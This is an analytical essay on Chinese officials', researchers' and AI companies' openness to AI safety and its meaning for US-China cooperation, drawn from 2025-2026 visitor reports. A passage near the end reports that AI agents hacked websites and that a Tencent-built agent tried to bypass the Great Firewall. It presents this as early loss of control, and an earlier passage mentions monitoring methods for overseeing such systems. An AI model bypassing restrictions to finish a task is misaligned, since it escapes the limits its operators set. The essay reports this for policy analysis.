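# How open Chinese officials and researchers are to discussing AI safety, and what that says about future cooperation

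## What openness to AI safety means, and whose openness is in question

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. It covers ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice, and much larger dangers from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build most of those models, so any international agreement to limit the dangers needs both governments. Much American policy depends on a guess about whether Chinese officials, and the scientists and companies around them, care about AI safety at all.

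Many Americans assume that Chinese officials and researchers are not open to discussing AI safety, or that it would make no difference if they were. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) sets out the usual argument in four steps: the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it cannot slow down unless China does; China won't; so the United States can't either. House Speaker Mike Johnson reasoned similarly in September 2026, when he ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The argument depends on its third step, and Thompson notes that people who rely on it often begin by saying they are not China experts.

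Closer observers disagree. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, called the argument "complete BS" in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, saying that China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States or Europe. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to China in spring 2026 to press the American case on loss of control, which is when people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. They came back urging collaboration. Another traveller, who grew up in China and toured almost every major Chinese AI company that April, reports in *Mandate of AI* that many researchers there were absorbed in the technology "with almost monastic intensity" and did not seem to feel responsible for the fate of humanity.

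Official conduct is no easier to interpret. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed a call by American AI executives to slow down as "fearmongering". By the end of the month, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

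### Four degrees of openness

Some of the conflict disappears once "open" stops standing for four different things.

Willingness to discuss AI safety is the least demanding form of openness. An official who answers a foreigner's questions about runaway AI, or a professor who joins a panel on it, has shown only this willingness. Agreement on which risks matter means that both sides would list the same dangers in roughly the same order. Making a sacrifice to reduce a danger could mean that a company holds back a model it could sell, or that a ministry imposes tests that slow an industry it wants to grow. Acceptance of mutual obligations goes furthest, because a government that accepts them binds itself to another government and may have to let outsiders check whether it is keeping its word.

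A person can be willing to discuss AI's dangers and still reject limits on its development. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research centre in Shenzhen, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of highly advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington research institute, counts that paper among the early signs that influential Chinese scientists were thinking about catastrophe. But in December 2026, Gao told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and rejected restrictions that would hinder it, as reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Observers could therefore accurately describe him as open or closed, depending on whether they asked about the dangers or about a slowdown.

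People often conflate the last two degrees. Chinese regulators review generative AI services before companies can offer them to the public, and Graylin says they have reviewed more than 700 models. Review takes Chinese companies time and money, but the state imposed it for its own reasons and does not have to answer to other countries for it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, presents this kind of separate action as a strength, calling it "AI safety in parallel" and describing it as modest and pragmatic. The September 2026 agreement does create mutual obligations, though very light ones. The two governments agreed to talk and to open a channel, but as Lee points out, neither agreed to slow anything down.

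Bargaining theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it insincerely. A costly signal requires the sender to give something up, so an insincere party would be unlikely to send it. Most conference speeches are cheap talk in this sense, even when the speaker is sincere.

Chinese leaders also have reasons to talk about safety whatever they believe about it. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that as Chinese models catch up, these leaders gain more from showing foreign audiences that they share their concerns. Lu says this applies particularly in markets where the leaders want those models adopted, but leaves open whether their change in tone is strategic or opportunistic.

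### One word for safety and security

Agreement on AI risks is hard to establish between Chinese and English speakers because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". At a July 2024 meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to set up a supervision system for AI *anquan*. BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) calls this an "AI security supervision system", while AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it an "AI safety supervision system".

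The second translation seems to be a commitment to create a body that tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, and many observers took it as a sign of a coming Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The first could equally be a commitment to better defend the state, its networks and public order. Neither translator made a mistake. English-language Chinese media sometimes use both words together. China Daily's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) says in a single sentence that the amended law provides for "security risk monitoring" and "AI safety regulations".

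"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控), a standard term in Chinese AI policy, is just as broad. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also writing for DigiChina, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its possible meanings. "Loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) is narrower, so Arcesati and others noticed when Xi used it at the July 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual government-backed event in Shanghai.

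The names for advanced AI also cause confusion. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though speakers define it differently. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese institutions, explains that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which can be far less capable. The White House announced the September agreement as a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council wrote only "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which prints both versions.

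Analysts disagree about how much the translation of *anquan* matters. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that ten of the seventeen had also contributed to government *anquan* standards that list violations of "core socialist values" as the first risk. On this view, the companies were thinking first of political security.

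The objection is better supported as an account of Chinese companies' legal obligations than of their beliefs, since a company can obey the censor and still worry about losing control of AI. Later official guidance is also hard to square with a purely political reading. China's main AI standards body released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as reflecting growing concern about loss of control and about abuse of open-source models.

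A speaker who discusses *anquan* can have any of several dangers in mind. Misuse means that people turn AI to harmful ends, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control means that the danger comes from the system itself. Military risk comes from AI in weapons and command systems, and includes the fear that a machine might one day make a nuclear decision. Content control is different in kind, because the "harm" is speech that the Party forbids. A single test sometimes covers more than one of these dangers. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes FlagEval, a model evaluation tool from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose "safety and values" section checks whether a model helps with cyberattacks and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP".

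Some of these dangers offer more room for cooperation than others. Neither government wants terrorists to have AI-designed pathogens, but few people in a democracy would want to help with censorship. A government confident in its political control may also worry less about losing control of machines. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Xi has said that AI must stay under human control, and Lee asks which humans would have that control.

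### Who can commit the Chinese state

Foreigners who describe "China's" attitude have usually met a few people from one or two of the groups below. The table draws mainly on Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), and on Lee for the agencies' interests.

| Group | Part in AI policy | Main interests | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership: Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee | Sets priorities for ministries, security services and army | Growth, stability, national strength | Can commit the state |
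| Foreign Ministry | Speaks for China in international AI talks | Diplomatic influence, often through the UN and Chinese-led bodies | Can negotiate, but cannot direct other ministries |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Main regulator of public AI services; reviews them before launch | Control of information and data | Can bind companies at home |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Industrial policy and standards; planning and infrastructure | Fast adoption of AI across the economy | Can steer industry at home |
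| Security ministries and the army | Intelligence, policing, military AI | Regime security, military strength | Can constrain what negotiators offer |
| State-backed laboratories | Build and test models | Technical breakthroughs, support for Chinese industry | Can advise |
| Universities and think tanks close to government | Research, policy advice, meetings with foreigners | Influence on policy, international standing | Can advise |
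| Large technology firms | Build models and sell them through existing businesses | Revenue, good standing with regulators | Can bind only themselves |
| Start-ups | Build models, often with fewer resources | Technical reputation, growth, in some cases AGI | Can bind only themselves |

Authority in this system is concentrated at the top and shared unevenly among the people foreigners meet. Asia Society's analysts write that the Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI. The Commerce Ministry has trade tools and a place in the current talks, since China and the United States held their first AI dialogue of 2026 within their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Higher bodies can still intervene in its work. The same analysts expect some of the most important people to stay out of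 sight, including Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the Party commission above the CAC.

The ministries also have different priorities. Lee says the main argument in China is between control and speed. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security mostly favour control. MIIT and the NDRC are responsible for spreading AI through the economy, under a plan that aims for more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. People who worry mainly about frontier risk are a smaller group, and Lee judges that they have far less institutional authority than either camp.

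That community is nonetheless the one most foreign safety researchers know. It includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and tracks Chinese research, policy and company practice. In July 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory published a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several of the leading institutions also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network presented abroad as China's counterpart to national AI safety institutes. Unlike the American institute, which is a government agency, CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, and Asia Society's analysts note that none of its leading figures holds formal negotiating authority.

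Companies face other pressures. Lee argues that a politically embarrassing answer from a chatbot can immediately endanger a Chinese developer's business, which makes it hard to put distant catastrophes first. Many of these companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can recall after release. Graylin counts about 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen alone. Companies with this strategy would lose a lot by accepting limits on release. Companies and officials also view American safety proposals in light of export controls, the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips and related technology. Americans, meanwhile, complain about distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for a slowdown and also asked Washington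 not to sell China powerful chips, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Diplomats classify meetings by who attends. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks bring together officials and outside experts, and Track 2 talks involve only unofficial experts. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have convened Track 2 talks for years. Promises made at Track 2 don't bind governments, but they may still reach China's leaders because some Chinese experts have access to them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* records that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at WAIC that July that self-improving AI could escape human control.

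## What visitors to Chinese policy forums and universities reported

Americans who raised AI safety at Chinese forums and universities in 2025 and 2026 mostly found people willing to discuss it, but came home with different ideas of what worried those people. Some heard growing concern about losing control of AI. Others concluded that Chinese regulators and companies still thought mainly about data and forbidden speech. Much of the difference comes from which meetings each visitor attended.

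### The April 2026 trip

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren visited Shanghai and Beijing from 22 to 28 April 2026 to discuss a single danger. They stress that none of them represented the US government, but two had worked in it. Kelly, now at the Institute for Security and Technology, is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the staff of the National Security Council. Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Elmgren, a former OpenAI employee, studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Their Chinese listeners could reasonably have assumed that anything they told the visitors would reach Washington.

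The visitors spoke at two conferences, the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and the 12th China and Globalization Forum in Beijing, and each made a different part of the argument. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to explain why the moment called for restraint. Elmgren described how people might supervise systems too complex to check by hand, using layers of monitoring, research into models' internal workings, and oversight by other AI systems. Kelly presented a method adapted from the way intelligence analysts look for early signals of a coming crisis. The three also met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry, and had some of their most substantive conversations in hallways and over meals.

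The three visitors wanted to find out whether there was any basis for a structured US-China dialogue on the subject, and they concluded that there was. Readers have to take this on trust, because the visitors quote no Chinese participant and describe no question, objection or counter-proposal. They also do not say who paid for the trip. They may have withheld details to protect people who had spoken privately, but they were also writing to persuade. They published on 13 May, just before Trump met Xi in Beijing, and argued that engaging China on AI served American interests. Their account is good evidence that conference organisers in two Chinese cities gave Americans a platform to talk about loss of control, and that officials were among those who met them, but it does not show what the officials thought.

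In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a post written after the May summit, Elmgren and Koh report "significant concern" among Chinese counterparts about Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had released only on a limited basis. They count this among several signs that the two countries' perceptions of risk are converging, though they do not say who the counterparts were.

A Chinese expert might fear Mythos because it could escape its makers' control, or because American agencies could use it against Chinese networks. The second fear would be a reason to build a Chinese equivalent as quickly as possible.

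The distinction matters for Elmgren and Koh's proposal of a voluntary channel through which civilian agencies would notify each other of AI malfunctions, stolen models and similar emergencies. They acknowledge that China might demand concessions for taking part, but argue that neither government would use the channel as leverage if both expected to benefit from it. That argument holds only if the two governments fear roughly the same things.

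### Nathan Labenz and the Tsinghua safety hub

Nathan Labenz, who hosts an American podcast about AI, describes his two weeks in China in July 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026). He paid for his own flights and hotels and accepted about half a dozen meals from his hosts. He discloses that Anthropic sponsors the podcast and that he disagrees with the company over China, and says he generally comes across as a China dove. He names none of the people he met, to protect them, so listeners can check his claims about public events and documents but not his accounts of conversations.

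Labenz went to Beijing for a public event that few foreigners heard about. A couple of days before WAIC opened, Tsinghua University's College of AI launched a hub for AI safety research with a full day of speeches and papers. Labenz found no English-language coverage, but Tsinghua posted a Chinese headline on 21 July reporting the launch of the hub (roughly, the "Qingzhi AI Safety Hub") and an international symposium alongside it.

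Speakers repeatedly said they hoped their institute would become like Constellation, in Berkeley, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which both give safety researchers a place to work together and exchange ideas. They had counted about sixteen such hubs around the world and wanted theirs to join the top tier. They planned to host foreign researchers in Beijing and to pay for their own students to work at hubs abroad. One of the five founding board members is a European professor who is taking up a post at Tsinghua. The researchers presenting that day showed the logos of Western organisations that had inspired their work, including Apollo Research and METR, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

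Praise for foreign institutes is easy to give at a launch with foreign guests in the audience. A foreign appointment and paid placements abroad are stronger evidence of interest in cooperation, if the hub follows through on them. Organisers said that neither the government nor the university had funded the hub, and Labenz came away thinking the money was philanthropic. He had found that Chinese non-profits usually keep to uncontroversial social services, so he took the hub as a sign that AI safety had become respectable enough for donors to support. One gift from a donor he could not identify is weak support for that conclusion.

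Labenz's best-known exchange was with a professor who had published widely on AI safety. Labenz asked whether colleagues compared their "p(doom)" over lunch, meaning their personal estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and whether they read *AI 2027*, an American scenario in which AI advances very quickly amid rivalry with China. The professor said no to both, called *AI 2027* "too political", and asked whether Americans really compared their p(doom) estimates.

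Labenz attributes the professor's surprise to how the field developed in each country. In the United States, a few wealthy donors supported people with unfashionable ideas, who founded non-profit organisations. In China, most safety research comes from universities, where academics build their careers gradually and have little to gain from seeming strange. The work he saw there focused more on reliability and protecting children than on speculation about remote disasters.

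His explanation fits the question about p(doom) better than the one about *AI 2027*. The professor objected to the scenario because it was political, which suggests that even a specialist in AI safety may avoid a text about US-China rivalry, whatever he thinks of its technical forecasts. A visitor who listens for the terms Californians use could miss real concern about catastrophe. The visitor could just as easily overestimate that concern, because a familiar logo on a slide does not show how dangerous the speaker thinks AI is.

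Wherever Labenz went, people wanted to talk about agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. They asked how anyone would keep control of software that acts by itself, and expected robots to raise the same problem. He came away thinking that chatbot censorship had become routine and that companies felt they had largely solved it, though many Americans assume it is all that Chinese AI safety involves.

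In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, recorded shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington, Labenz also reports that nobody he met in China described AI as a race. One person spoke to him at length about relations with the United States and ended with words that Labenz wrote down as he heard them, "There could be war. I'm really worried about that."

The absence of the word "race" is weak evidence about how China will behave. People may avoid it out of courtesy to an American guest, and Labenz himself says that most Chinese start-ups are racing to catch up. He says Chinese people feel strongly about falling behind because they remember the "century of humiliation", when stronger foreign powers dominated a technologically weaker China, and because they see American chip restrictions as an attempt to keep them down. China could therefore reject the idea of a race and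 still refuse to slow down.

Labenz concludes that people in China do care about AI safety, and he has good grounds for this, at least for the researchers he met. He also concludes that foreign advocates who went to China to discuss the subject achieved something, but he is less sure of this because both countries are building the same technology and would probably have run into the same problems anyway. Either the advocates' influence or these shared problems would explain the familiar research topics at Tsinghua.

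His access had limits, some of which he points out. Organisers kept him out of several closed sessions because his main credential was a podcast. He speaks no Chinese, and the live translation of one panel was so poor that he could not follow it. Someone told him that some Chinese people see AI safety as a Western ploy to slow their country down. He met nobody who said so, but a person who believed it would have had little reason to seek him out.

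He asked repeatedly whether anyone was trying to build AI on Confucian values, but found no such project. A professor told him that their generation probably knew less about traditional philosophy than any other in Chinese history, because they were all engineers. Three months earlier, Beall had made a Confucian case for restraint, which may have been less familiar to some of his audience than he expected.

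### Different rooms at the World AI Conference

WAIC is large enough that two visitors can come away with opposite impressions. Advisor Perspectives' *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies* (2025) describes heated arguments that a columnist overheard in the halls in July 2025, about how agents from hundreds of companies would work together, which language models were easiest for developers to build on, and whether humanoid robots were tools or companions. Concordia AI's review of the same conference concentrates on a plenary session about safety, private meetings held by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and workshops and policy dialogues around the main event. Concordia ran its own safety forum there, so it knew where to find the safety discussions. The columnist's notes are a better guide to what most people at the conference came for.

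Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, attended the 2026 conference and describes it in DigiChina's collection. In the exhibition hall, the start-up Moonshot AI offered visitors who followed it on social media a chance to win free use of its models. Its new Kimi K3 model was causing an uproar in Washington that week. "This is the next DeepSeek moment!" a member of staff told her, referring to the Chinese company whose cheap, capable model had shaken American investors the year before.

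Officials and academics spoke in a building across the street. Sacks noticed how carefully they chose their words, and explains that companies study such speeches to learn what the state wants. The smaller sessions she attended discussed how to govern AI agents in more detail. Participants asked whether an agent should have legal status and bear liability, and whether every humanoid robot should carry an identity number from factory to scrapyard so its safety could be monitored in real time. They also discussed technical standards for agents that operate across borders, and what happens to consent rules when agents need so much personal data.

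The safety questions she lists are serious, but none is about a system escaping human control. Ran Guo, a researcher affiliated with the Asia Society, heard even less on that subject at events in Beijing and Shanghai from 9 to 19 July, including a workshop on AI safety and security at Tongji University. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Guo writes that the two themes that stood out were data governance and medical AI. Many of the practitioners and policymakers Guo encountered saw AI governance mainly as a matter of how to use and protect data.

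The sharpest disagreement is between Graylin and Paul Triolo, another Asia Society fellow, in the same collection. Graylin had already dismissed the claim that China won't slow down, but contacts close to Chinese regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Developers followed the government's rules, already found them burdensome, and gave little priority to loss of control, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Graylin concludes that proposals built around loss of control are unlikely to win support in Beijing. He expects more from proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

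Triolo had also attended WAIC in 2025, and he was struck by how much had changed in a year. He writes that Chinese discussions of *anquan* had mostly concerned public safety and social stability, but that this was beginning to shift. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on AI safety "could have been written by me". China is spreading safety work across many organisations, so Triolo now thinks foreigners were looking for the wrong thing when they spent two years asking where its AI safety institute was. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the engineers to test other developers' large models because it builds its own. At WAIC its director, Zhou Bowen, described a system for testing models and agents continuously throughout their life cycle. Institutes in Beijing, including one led by the scientist Zeng Yi, concentrate on defining which risks to test for, and Zeng's group includes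 threats to human existence.

Graylin and Triolo disagree less about the facts than about their importance. Graylin drew mainly on companies and people near the regulators, while Triolo drew mainly on laboratories and policy institutes. Triolo concedes that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can legally demand access to another company's unreleased model, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. His boldest claim is that China has largely settled whether advanced AI needs dedicated safety institutions. He bases this on a week among people who work in such institutions and were already likely to believe they are needed.

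Graylin's forecast also calls for some caution, because regulators who had spent three years policing content would naturally describe their work that way in July 2026, in the same week that Xi publicly warned about loss of control. Sacks expects companies to read such speeches for guidance, so Graylin may have recorded their priorities just before they started to change. For now, Graylin gives the better account of what companies had to do, while Triolo gives the better account of what Chinese researchers were preparing to do.

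One closed meeting supports Triolo's account. On the evening of 18 July, CnAISDA brought together more than seventy people, including members of American and British delegations and science officials from foreign embassies. According to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Andrew Yao opened the session by naming misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as risks. Yao is one of China's most prominent scientists and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Participants then discussed how to evaluate models and whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. The hosts wrote this summary, and like most of its kind it records no disagreement. But it shows that loss of control was on the agenda of a Chinese-run meeting, whereas the April visitors had to raise the subject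 themselves.

Graylin also heard support for practical forms of cooperation. Several people told him, unprompted, that they would like an international standard for safety evaluations, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. At a session on AGI, speakers argued that China and the United States could cooperate without trusting each other or passing the same laws, as long as they agreed on a vocabulary for AI incidents, a form for reporting them, and thresholds for deciding which were serious. Their precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet warships operating close to one another during the Cold War.

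The same contacts doubted that the United States would keep any agreement it signed. They most often asked Graylin for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, a request with no direct connection to safety. Graylin calls it specific, reversible and easy to verify. He also gives the sceptics' reply that Washington would be handing over real capability in exchange for goodwill. Chinese participants can be sincere about safety and still hope to get something in return for discussing it.

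### Participants in long-running dialogues

People who attend the same unofficial dialogue year after year get to know each other and can notice when a position changes, which is harder on a one-week trip. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, has spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue with Chinese experts on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he and Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution discuss why such talks should continue despite the rivalry between the two countries. They describe AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats as shared worries.

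Those are close to the subjects that Graylin thought most promising, and scientists have recently focused on similar ones. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023 and has met in Beijing and Shanghai, held its fifth session in London in 2026. Yao and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio attended, and participants discussed how to prevent AI-enabled attacks from harming whole societies, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Misuse is an easier subject for rivals than loss of control, because each side can treat it as a threat from outsiders, while discussing loss of control requires them to talk about the systems that their own companies are building.

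In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund brought former officials and experts to Beijing for four days of off-the-record talks on the digital economy, the eighth round in a series. In the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), the two delegations recommended a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on "loss of control" scenarios. They also called for official talks on AI safety and security, focused on compatible ways of testing models, and agreed that there was "some urgency" about settling a framework for them.

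Both delegations put their names to this document, which makes it stronger evidence than a visitor's memory of a conversation. The Chinese delegation included the dean of Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits, the executive secretary of the Chinese semiconductor industry's association and a specialist in the World Trade Organization. Most foreign advocates meet safety researchers, but these participants from other fields were also willing to endorse talks about loss of control.

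It is harder to judge how much the delegates cared about loss of control, because a consensus text doesn't show who proposed each clause and who only let it pass. The recommendation on loss of control is one of six on AI. The document also includes recommendations that Washington consider easing visas for Chinese scholars and that both governments permit more trade in chips. Delegates who came for the trade clauses could have accepted the one on loss of control without giving anything up.

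They at least acknowledged that *anquan* and the American term "AI security" cover different dangers, and they recommended more work to find common ground.

Participants judged official contacts on digital issues "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained", and said that Track 2 was often the only place where the two countries could discuss these issues in substance. People who take part in Track 2 are likely to favor it, but the state of official talks in October 2025 supported their view. The two governments had opened AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and had not yet resumed them. The delegates wanted the talks on loss of control to be free from "bilateral pressures", so they evidently expected the wider relationship to interfere.

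## What visitors to Chinese AI companies reported

The people who attend policy forums and unofficial dialogues already have something to say about governing AI, and they are mostly not the engineers who build China's models. In late April and early May 2026, a group of American and British writers and researchers visited the country's leading AI companies to meet those engineers, and heard much less about catastrophe than visitors to the forums had. Some engineers called safety research overrated, and others considered AI safety the government's responsibility. Yet some were also working on a problem that occupies Western safety researchers, how to stop AI agents from doing things nobody wants.

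SAIL Media arranged nine or ten days of meetings in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The group met with DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and others, though not every member attended every meeting. Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnected, estimates that the researchers he met came from about 85 per cent of China's leading laboratories.

The tour came at a delicate time for Chinese companies to host Americans. On 27 April, the first day of the tour, Chinese regulators ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up founded by Chinese engineers. White (2026) adds in *Eight Days in China* that regulators had just privately told several companies, including Moonshot, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. White, who oversees AI technology at the Linux Foundation, an American open-source organisation,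 was also on the tour.

### AGI as a machine that can do my job

Technicians at Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, made the bluntest remarks. Alex Colville, who was then covering Chinese AI for the China Media Project, reports in China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that they told the group AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models, because the company had too little computing power. One of them worried more about AI's effect on the job market than about threats to human existence, and took AGI to mean an AI that could do his own work as well as he could.

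Researchers at several laboratories gave Xu almost the same definition, "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" They said it cheerfully, and he thought they were excited by the idea of building something more capable than themselves. A Moonshot researcher half-seriously called AGI the "friends you make along the way". A screen in Z.ai's showroom displayed a message that the company's progress towards AGI was, and always would be, 42 per cent, a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Graylin, on a separate trip to WAIC that July, found Chinese laboratories describing AGI similarly, as AI "smart enough to do human work".

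A machine that met this definition could replace an AI researcher, so it could help to design its own successor. Many Western safety researchers fear that process more than any other, but the engineers didn't mention it. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, suggests in *Mandate of AI* that Silicon Valley expects software that builds better software in a loop, while Chinese thinking leans towards machines that have to work in the physical world, in factories, in hospitals and on roads.

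The shortage of computing power is real. Kai Williams, another traveller, made it the main lesson of *A big lesson of my China visit* in Understanding AI, citing an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. But the shortage justifies Moonshot's lack of interest only if it prevents the company from building a dangerous model. Less than three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, the open-weight model that alarmed Washington during WAIC. According to Xu, some Chinese laboratories also devote three-fifths of their computing power to research, and others about half. They use it to make models more capable and cheaper to run, but they could use some of it for safety.

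Several developers at WAIC told Graylin that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more chips, because companies without enough chips are likely to cut corners. This is hard to reconcile with what the Moonshot technicians said, because if the shortage keeps Chinese models too weak to be dangerous, more chips would add to the danger. If the shortage instead prevents testing, more chips would help only if companies used them for testing, and people who consider safety research overrated seem unlikely to do so.

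White's impression was milder. He writes that most major laboratories employ safety researchers who do genuine work, but that they focus on content moderation, regulatory compliance and preventing misuse. He heard very little about threats to human existence.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, had trouble getting any opinion at all. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he writes that brilliant researchers who spoke good English responded with "simple confusion" when he asked them basic questions about the wider effects of AI. They saw their role as building the best model. Z.ai may be an exception. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert told the podcast host Grace Shao that the company was "very AGI-pilled", meaning that its people took the prospect of AGI seriously, though he did not say that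 it worried them.

### Agents that break into websites

Engineers had much more to say about agents. A developer who trained agents told Colville that the main challenge was preventing them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written an internal safety framework and had also drawn on the work of METR, the American testing organisation. Engineers had been working on such problems for months before the CAC issued its guidance on agents, which came out after the tour.

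Colville had seen the problem himself when he tested a version of the agent OpenClaw that Tencent had built into its WeChat app. The agent tried to get past the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, to look for information.

An agent that hacks a website to finish a task has bypassed a restriction in a way its developers didn't intend. This is a small-scale example of what safety researchers mean by losing control of an AI system. The engineers were therefore working on an early form of a danger that some of them dismissed when visitors called it superintelligence. In July, Labenz found the same eagerness to discuss agents. Chinese engineers are likely to show more concern about safety when asked about agents than when asked about the end of the world.

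But the evidence for this work is thin. Colville does not name the company or describe what its framework requires, and a framework that nobody outside the company has seen may not stop a release. He also reports that competition was pushing companies to bring agents to market as fast as possible, and he found a "deal-with-it-later pragmatism" at every laboratory. The use of METR's work is more encouraging, because it means at least one Chinese team was adopting American safety methods without an agreement between the two governments.

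### Leaving safety to the government

When Xu's companions asked researchers about AI safety, the researchers agreed that AI should not do bad things, but thought their government "should and can figure out" how to prevent that. Xu sees a practical reason for this view. An American researcher who worries about AI can go on podcasts, argue in public or lobby legislators. A junior researcher in China has no comparable way to influence policy, so there is little point in spending time on the question.

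Wang describes an unwritten social contract in which the state decides what AI is for and companies build it. Under this contract, questions about lost jobs, inequality and the meaning of human life belong to the state and the academic institutions it funds. Lambert first attributed the researchers' reticence to humility, then corrected his Interconnects article to say that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

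Wang also suspects that researchers were being careful in front of Westerners who might write down what they said, which she calls "the wisdom of what not to say". The heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are working towards AGI, but their employees told the visitors only that they hoped to replace themselves.

If she is right, some of the visitors mistook caution for indifference. Her explanation fits Moonshot poorly, because Colville found the meeting there strikingly informal, and a nervous employee would be unlikely to call safety research overrated when Chinese leaders insist that AI must be safe. It fits better elsewhere. In a comment under Lambert's article in Interconnects, a reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories he had named wrote that superintelligence requires people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", and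 that power and a pure engineering mindset often overwhelm broader perspectives. Nobody can verify who wrote this, but some engineers very likely hold such views, and the visitors heard nothing like them in their meetings.

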